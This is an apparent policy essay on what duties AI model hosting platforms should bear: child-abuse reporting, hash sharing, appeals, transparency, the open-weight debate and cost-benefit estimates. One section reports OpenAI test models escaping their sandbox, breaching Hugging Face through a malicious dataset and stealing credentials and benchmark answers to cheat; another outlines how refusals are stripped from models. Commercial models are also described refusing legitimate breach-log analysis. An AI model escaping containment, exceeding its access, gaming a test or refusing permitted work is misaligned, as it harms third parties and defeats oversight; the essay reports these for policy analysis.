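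Smaller companies send poor reports too. NCMEC lists 12 companies, including the image-software company Invoke, for which more than half of the reports did not show where the offence had happened. A small hosting platform would probably send similarly incomplete reports unless the authorities told it exactly which details they needed.

Feedback seems to improve reports. In spring 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley asked eight companies to explain the quality of their reports, which made up 81% of the total, according to The Washington Times (2026). NCMEC later told him that all eight had significantly improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. NCMEC is well placed to judge this, although the quoted letter gives no figures.

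### How can heavier fines make reports less useful?

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains over-reporting with a mathematical model of a bank and a government. The bank can pay to check a transfer, which gives it an imperfect indication of whether the money is criminal. It then decides whether to file a report. The government knows only whether the bank filed one, not how suspicious the bank was, and decides how thoroughly to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers money laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

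Suppose 100 of 10,000 transfers are criminal, and the bank's check is right 90% of the time. The check would mark 90 criminal transfers and 990 innocent ones as suspicious. In Takáts's model, the government's best response is to investigate each transfer in proportion to the chance that it is criminal. If it fully investigates 1% of unreported transfers, it should investigate about 74% of the reported ones.

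| | Bank reports only suspicious transfers | Bank reports every transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,080 | 10,000 |
| Share of reports that are right | 8.3% | 1% |
| Full investigations | about 890 | about 890 |
| Criminal transfers uncovered | 67 | 9 |

The government does the same amount of work in both cases, but it uncovers far fewer crimes when the bank reports everything, because it then has to choose what to investigate at random, just as it would without any reports.

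The bank's choice depends on the fine. If a transfer passes the check, there is still a 0.112% chance that it is criminal, and a 1% chance that the government would find out. The bank will report it anyway if the expected fine is higher than the cost of a report:

0.00112 × 0.01 × fine > cost of one report

If a report costs $100 in staff time, the bank will report everything once the fine exceeds about $8.9 million. If each check costs $10, a fine below about $230,000 also fails, because the bank would save money by not checking its customers at all. Between those two amounts, the bank checks every transfer and reports only the suspicious ones.

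Takáts compared the model with American data. Fines by the US Treasury's financial crimes unit for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed annually grew by an average of 20,381 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by 44,531 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined.

These trends fit the model but don't prove it. Investigators had other priorities after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and prosecutors may have charged the same people with different crimes.

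There is also evidence that pressure on banks can improve reporting. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections, using other banks as a comparison group. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which stronger incentives help up to a point. It also suggests that inspections can work without a heavy fine for every mistake.

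Platforms have a similar incentive to over-report. In The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024), Shelby Grossman says the system encourages platforms "to report potentially borderline content", because they can face fines if they knew about illegal material and did not report it. The REPORT Act, passed that year, raised the maximum fines and extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement. Reports of trafficking rose by 323% in 2025. NCMEC thinks these figures give a more realistic picture of the crime. The wider duty probably explains much of the rise, so it is unclear how much the higher fines contributed.

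### What penalties would suit a platform?

Over-reporting could be worse on platforms than at banks, because software can file reports almost for free. If a report in the example cost $1 instead of $100, the bank would report everything once the fine exceeded about $89,000, but would not check its customers unless the fine was at least $112,000. So no fine would lead it to both check carefully and report selectively.

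Takáts proposes charging a fee for each report. This would discourage weak reports, but a fee for reporting a possible crime against a child would be hard to defend. A better option for platforms is to require a person to explain in a few sentences why a user or upload is suspicious. This would also make weak reports take more work, and give the police useful information. Exact matches with confirmed child abuse images would not need an explanation.

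Platforms could also mark reports as urgent, probable or uncertain. Takáts's result depends on the government not knowing how suspicious the bank was, so honest labels would reduce the problem. But companies would have to use the labels properly, and some don't do that with the CyberTipline's box for memes.

A regulator should mainly penalise platforms that have no reasonable procedures or that hide what they know, rather than platforms that miss a single case. Since it is rarely possible to tell from an image which model produced it, the authorities would seldom discover that a platform had failed to report a case. Fines for missed cases would be rare and depend largely on luck. Inspectors could instead check a sample of the platform's decisions, including decisions not to report.

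Takáts assumes that the bank is an honest informant. That assumption does not fit a platform that knowingly earns money from tools for abuse. Large fines or criminal charges make more sense for such a platform, because their purpose is to deter its own misconduct.

### Who could receive reports about models?

No authority in the US or the EU is clearly responsible for collecting reports about dangerous models from hosting platforms. In the US, a platform can report child abuse material to NCMEC and other crimes to the FBI. NCMEC accepts files other than images and videos, but confirming what a model does could require generating illegal images.

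In the EU, platforms must tell the police about suspected threats to life or safety. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the European Commission was examining AI Forensics' findings about Hugging Face and had pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The Commission was responding to a public study by outside researchers, not to a report from the platform.

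The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a public record of AI incidents. Its entry on the same findings, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary. The record is useful to researchers, but it carries no power to investigate anyone and is unsuitable for confidential evidence.

Platforms would do better to report to a national contact point, like those for explosives precursors. The contact point would need staff who can test models, legal permission to hold illegal ones and a way to pass urgent cases to the police. Britain's AI Security Institute has much of the technical skill, but it is a research body, not a police force or regulator.

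American law also makes it risky for the government to require platforms to search for child abuse material. Grossman and colleagues explain that courts have so far treated platforms' searches as voluntary and private. If the government told a platform what to look for, the platform might count as its agent. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the state, would then apply, and a court might exclude the evidence. Congress would therefore take less legal risk by requiring platforms to report what they find than by requiring them to search. Even NCMEC has to be careful about telling companies how to improve their reports, because one court has treated it as part of the government.

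### Sharing lists of removed models

Platforms could share the hashes of models they remove, as NCMEC already does for images and videos. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that chose to use its list. Its analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash, because a mistake would spread to every company that uses the list.

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports that Civitai keeps its own small list of banned models and checks its whole collection against it every day. Civitai said it had removed 258 models optimised for child abuse imagery and blocked 380 attempts to upload such models. The number of blocked attempts is lower than the 400 in an earlier progress report, so these unaudited figures may not be exact.

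Invoke, which uses Thorn's shared list, had never blocked a match on its paid service. Perhaps nobody tried to upload a listed model there, or people altered the files first. Invoke cannot count attempts on the free version, which people run on their own computers.

Platforms can share information about accounts as well as files. Through Lantern, a programme of the industry group Tech Coalition, companies exchange warnings about accounts that may be exploiting children, and each company then investigates its own users. Meta has begun to share warnings about nudification apps this way. Sharing account details could catch an uploader who changes a file's hash but keeps the same email address. However, it carries a greater risk of error than sharing file hashes, since someone else may now have that address.

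A shared list should separate models that are illegal almost everywhere from those that only break one platform's rules. Platforms could automatically block an adapter that an authorised tester has confirmed produces child abuse imagery. For a celebrity adapter or an uncensored model, a match with the list should only prompt a review, because platforms have different rules and a researcher may have a good reason to publish it.

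The list should also stay private, because people looking for banned models could use the hashes to find copies, as 404 Media did.

### Notice, appeals and corrections

Platforms make many mistakes when they remove content. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and platforms reversed 30% of them. People are more likely to appeal a decision that seems wrong, so the error rate among all decisions is probably lower. But nearly 50 million reversals are a good reason not to automatically copy one platform's decisions to all the others.

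When a platform removes a model, it should tell the uploader why and whether the model is on a shared list. The uploader should have one place to appeal, and if the appeal succeeds, the correction should go to every platform that used the list entry. Each entry needs to refer to a particular version, so that a ban on the original file does not block safer versions, such as the models Civitai restored with added safeguards.

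Hugging Face's appeal process is fairly basic. Users can email complaints to its legal department, according to ConductAtlas. They can also go to a dispute body certified under EU law, and the company promises to take part in good faith.

A platform that reports an uploader to the police could tell the uploader that it has removed the model without mentioning the report. Banks are generally not allowed to tell customers that they have been reported, because a criminal who knew could destroy evidence or disappear. The uploader could not dispute a report they did not know about, so someone else, such as an independent inspector who reviews a sample of reports each year, would have to correct mistakes.

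Vetted organisations could help keep lists accurate. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", which national authorities approve. Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact transparency report 2025* says that one French trusted flagger sent 29,640 notices that year and 97% of them led to removal. The removal rate shows that platforms usually agreed with the organisation, but not that every removal was right.

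### What do platforms publish now?

In a July 2026 letter published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face how many hosted tools it had found that could make nonconsensual intimate images, how many it had removed, and how a victim could notify the company. Hugging Face does not appear to publish regular figures that would answer the first two questions. Civitai has given Thorn some numbers, but they mainly cover child safety, and Thorn did not check them.

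The Digital Services Act requires online services, except small companies, to publish data on their moderation at least once a year. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Online platforms must also send their reasons for individual moderation decisions to a public database.

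Anthropic writes that the common format's templates are "not always suitable" for its chatbot, Claude. They would also miss much of what matters about hosted models. For example, a count of removals gives the same weight to an adapter that nobody downloaded as to one with 100,000 downloads.

A platform should publish how many times people downloaded each kind of model before the platform removed it, how long removal took after the first complaint, and how many copies came back. It should also publish how many decisions it reversed and, where the authorities provide this information, how many of its reports led to an investigation. Voluntary publication is unlikely to be enough. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) examined companies' figures on child sexual exploitation and found that only about half of the companies released meaningful and reasonably accurate data.

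## Would stricter duties do more good than harm?

Narrow duties would probably do more good than harm, but checks on every user probably would not. Most of the public debate is about whether governments should restrict open-weight models at all, and its arguments apply only partly to hosting platforms. Nobody has measured what stricter duties would cost these platforms or how much misuse they would prevent.

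### Does easy access matter if experts don't need it?

Determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that offering altered models to everyone is "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

How much a ready-made uncensored copy helps a user depends on the model. Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal activity largely determines whether it refuses. To remove refusals, someone runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, finds the average difference in its activity, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that difference. Heretic, a free tool by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, automates such edits. For a small model, a ready-made copy therefore saves a user little time or money.

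A free uncensored copy saves users more when the model is one of the largest. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, has about 753 billion parameters, or learned numbers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). At one byte each, they would fill about ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, which would cost $720 a day at $3 an hour per chip. If GLM-5.3 is a similar size, removing its safeguards makes up most of the cost of trying an uncensored version for a day, and a free copy saves users that expense.

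Weidmann defends uncensored models by arguing that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". He is right that the edit doesn't teach a model anything, but a refusal may still be the main obstacle for someone who can't edit a model. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether platforms should host such models.

Supporters of stricter duties can also point out that platforms apply their own rules unevenly. Hugging Face forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. After it removed one GLM-5.3 derivative advertised for offensive cyber operations, the same uploader still offered another uncensored version that refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Removing only the model with the more explicit name mainly encourages uploaders to choose less explicit names. Requiring platforms to explain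 such decisions would help, but it would not settle which models they should remove.

Several policy groups have proposed duties for hosts. Thorn's principles for AI companies, which Civitai has signed, include assessing whether models can produce child abuse imagery before hosting them. AI Forensics wants Hugging Face to test image-editing Spaces automatically. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies, published a report in 2024 that suggests safeguards for each link in the AI supply chain, including hosting services. None of these proposals requires a ban on open-weight models.

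### The industry letter

On July 24, 2026, technology companies published an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Nvidia organised the letter, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). A copy with later signatures, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), lists more than 200 companies and other organisations, including Hugging Face, GitHub, Google and OpenAI.

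The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. A start-up can build on an advanced model without training its own or paying a leading developer for every task. Customers can keep their data on their own computers, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier. These are real benefits, although the letter gives no figures for them.

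The signatories concede that once a developer has released a model's weights, modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders still need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers find flaws a closed company might miss. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

This is a good case against prohibiting open weights, but a weaker one against duties for hosts, which the letter doesn't discuss. Sexual deepfakes are a demonstrated harm, and removing an adapter that makes them would not stop a hospital from running a language model on its own servers. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, could consistently tell Stokel-Walker that uncensored models were "certainly problematic" even though his company signed the letter.

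Many signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. If its purchase of Hugging Face goes through, Nvidia will have to pay to comply with any duties governments impose on the platform.

Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, objects that restrictions would get "everything precisely backwards". He compares open-weight models to Linux, the free operating system that much of the internet runs on. If developers can't use the best open models in the US, he argues, others will build the next generation of software on tools from elsewhere. He is mainly arguing against a ban on Chinese models, but the argument also applies to a duty on hosts if it covers only American platforms, since a developer could get the same file from Alibaba's ModelScope.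 It is weak against a duty to remove sexual deepfakes, because few software companies would choose a host based on whether it offers adapters for generating images of celebrities.

### What does Anthropic want?

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a company statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

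He instead proposed requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment risks arise when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and action against companies that copy American models on an industrial scale by training on their answers.

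Amodei's main disagreement with the letter is about defence. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years. Software companies can sometimes release a fix within days, so the balance may differ between fields. Amodei sensibly wants to settle these questions with tests instead of assumptions, but testing what a model can do won't by itself show whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

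Amodei's proposal would put the main duty on developers, and a host might only have to confirm that a model had passed testing. It would do nothing about small image adapters. Amodei also acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective.

Anthropic also has commercial reasons for its position, since it sells access to closed models that compete with open ones. When the government restricted Anthropic's own models in June, the company argued that such restrictions punish defenders. The Next Web contrasted that argument with the company's reluctance to sign. Neither point shows that Amodei is wrong about testing.

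### What is the US government planning?

Federal plans for open-weight models remain unsettled. On June 3, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework for testing advanced models before release (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Officials previewed the framework to AI companies on August 4. The reviews would be voluntary, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. Officials told the companies they were considering whether to include open models later.

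By mid-October the government had still not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the things left unclear, including which models the framework covers.

The government also considered restricting Chinese models but changed course after Silicon Valley protested, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder. Officials now defend open-weight models in general but accuse the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). By October 15, they had not put any company on the Entity List over such copying (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026).

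Pressure is growing in Congress, where the two House committees warned in their joint report of November 20 that someone can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They cited attacks on several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These attacks are better evidence of harm than a count of uncensored models, but they don't show that the attacker got anything from a hosting platform. The committees' recommendations include building American alternatives and finding out which models organisations are running. The committees can't make these recommendations binding without the rest of Congress.

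### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Both sides of this debate cite an attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could hack (OpenAI, 2026). It had made the models less likely to refuse and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The test, ExploitGym, ran in an isolated environment where the models' only connection to the outside world was a program that fetched software packages for them.

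The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to break out. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a computer with internet access. OpenAI believes the models inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to ExploitGym and went there to cheat.

The models got into Hugging Face's systems through an uploaded dataset. The site processes datasets automatically, and this one exploited two weaknesses to run code on one of the company's computers. One was in a feature that loads a dataset with its own program, and the other was in how the site read a configuration file. From there the models collected passwords and access keys and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. They eventually took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

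Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several suspicious signals. Staff then had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis did not send any of the stolen passwords in the logs outside the company.

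On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed the breach without knowing whose models were responsible. Five days later OpenAI, whose security team had noticed unusual activity on its own network, identified the models as its own. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces. It closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected computers and replaced the credentials. OpenAI shut down the research prototype and gave Hugging Face access to its programme for security professionals. On July 28 OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident.

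The breach shows that a capable open-weight model can be useful in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for hosting uncensored models, because Hugging Face used the version that Z.ai itself had published. Earlier approval for OpenAI's programme might also have solved the problem, although staff would have had to send stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face wrote that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a model ready on their own computers, which would be hard for a small company with a model as large as GLM-5.2.

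The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the incident is evidence against keeping AI in a "walled garden", because closed models carried out the attack. The incident does show that a developer can lose control of closed models. But OpenAI could shut down the prototype afterwards, which it could not have done if thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

The incident also supports requiring platforms to secure their own systems, a duty that has received less attention than screening. If the intruders had altered a popular model, everyone who downloaded it could have been at risk. Scanning model files would not have stopped this attack, because it came through a dataset. Identity checks would not have helped either, and if the platform had stored millions of passports, the intruders would have had much more to steal. Platforms need to isolate anything they run from uploaders and give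 it no access to useful passwords.

### Would the rules favour large platforms?

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a platform of any size has to spend $1 million a year on software, legal advice and record-keeping. That is 0.7% of Hugging Face's revenue, but half the revenue of a site that earns $2 million. The smaller site might close or sell itself to a larger one, which would weaken the competition praised in the industry letter.

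Nobody has measured the effect of stricter duties on model hosting, but some evidence comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small ones, so market concentration rose by 17%. The GDPR is much broader than a duty to screen models, so the study shows the likely direction of the effect more than its size.

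Lawmakers could exempt small hosts, as the Digital Services Act does for some duties. A full exemption would protect honest newcomers, but it would also cover small archives of banned models, the kind of site most likely to receive what larger platforms remove.

### Would platforms remove too much?

If a platform could be fined for leaving a model up but not for taking one down, it has a reason to remove any model it has doubts about. These removals might harm artists whose models draw nude figures and security researchers whose models write attack code.

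Copyright law has created a similar incentive for years, because American platforms can lose legal protection if they ignore a valid complaint. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample of automated removal requests, mostly sent to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that didn't match the copyrighted work, and 28% were of questionable validity for other reasons. These are errors in the requests, so they show how much a platform would wrongly remove if it complied with every one.

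Platforms could make more errors with models than with copies of films, because models are harder to judge, particularly under short deadlines. Appeals help an uploader who notices the removal and cares enough to object, but not people who would have used the model and never learn that it existed.

### Where do people go after a ban?

The re-uploads after Civitai's ban show that files moved, but not how many users followed. Studies of other websites measured people's behaviour more directly.

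In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), Brett Danaher, Jonathan Hersh and colleagues studied court orders that made British internet providers block piracy sites. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, users went to other piracy sites or hid their location, and visits to legal services did not increase. Blocking 53 sites in 2014 reduced piracy and raised the use of paid legal services by 7% to 12%. Users can switch easily when there is an obvious substitute, but switching is harder when many sites are blocked at once. A duty on all large model hosts should therefore achieve more than a ban by a single host.

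The effect might be weaker for models, because people keep the files they already have, or stronger, because a casual user has to find both the model file and software that works with it.

Rules that only some sites follow can also benefit those that ignore them. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025) examined American states that required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, fell by 51%. Searches for XVideos, a competitor that did not, rose by 48%, and searches for tools that hide a user's location rose by 24%. The study measured searches, not visits, but its results suggest that any rule foreign hosts can ignore could shift users to those hosts.

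People can also avoid hosts altogether. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA language model. About a week later someone posted them on 4chan through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another. No company stored all the files, so Meta could not have removed them with a single request. But BitTorrent lacks the model cards, sample images and one-click demonstrations that make hosting platforms easier for beginners to use.

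### How much misuse would a duty have to prevent?

A duty is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than its cost. The share of casual misuse it must prevent is therefore:

required reduction = yearly cost ÷ yearly harm from casual misuse

Suppose, using invented figures, that casual users of one large platform make sexual deepfakes of 10,000 people a year, and that sparing each victim is worth $5,000. The yearly harm would then be $50 million. For comparison, a few unadvertised Spaces in the AI Forensics experiment received about 650 requests to sexualise someone in one week.

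The table below compares four duties. An identity check costs the platform $1 and takes five minutes of the user's time, worth $1.67. Testing 2,000 uploads a day costs $2.2 million a year and wrongly flags 2% of harmless models, or about 14,600 a year. Each wrongful removal costs users $500. Three reviewers cost $450,000 a year and correct nine in ten mistakes. For the last column, we assume that 70% of the people a duty stops use another tool instead.

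| Duty | Yearly cost | Share of misuse it must prevent | Share it must stop if 70% go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the identity of 3,000 uploaders | $8,000 | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Test every upload, with staff review | $3.4 million | 7% | 23% |
| Test every upload and remove whatever the test flags | $9.5 million | 19% | 63% |
| Check the identity of all 18 million users | $48 million | 96% | Impossible |

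Checking a few thousand uploaders would be worthwhile even if it barely worked, although this estimate leaves out people who stop publishing because they need to stay anonymous. Checking everyone would almost never be worth the cost. Whether upload tests do more good than harm depends mostly on the review. Without it, wrongful removals would cost more than three times as much as the tests.

If the harm were only $5 million a year, testing every upload with staff review would have to prevent 68% of it to justify the cost, even if nobody moved to another platform. Tiered screening would cost less. Stricter duties could also lead platforms to remove harmless models, and the loss would depend on how useful those models were. Removing an adapter for drawing one celebrity would end few uses, while removing a capable language model might end thousands.

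A duty's effect on casual misuse doesn't show how well it would prevent rare disasters. A cyberattack that did $1 billion of damage once every 20 years would also cost $50 million a year on average, but a log-in page or a short delay would do little to stop the people capable of it. Thorough tests of the most capable models might be worth more. Testing 20 models a year at $100,000 each would cost a platform $2 million, so the tests would need to reduce the risk of such an attack by 4% to cover their cost. Refusing to host the models found to be dangerous could achieve that only if attackers couldn't easily get them from another host.
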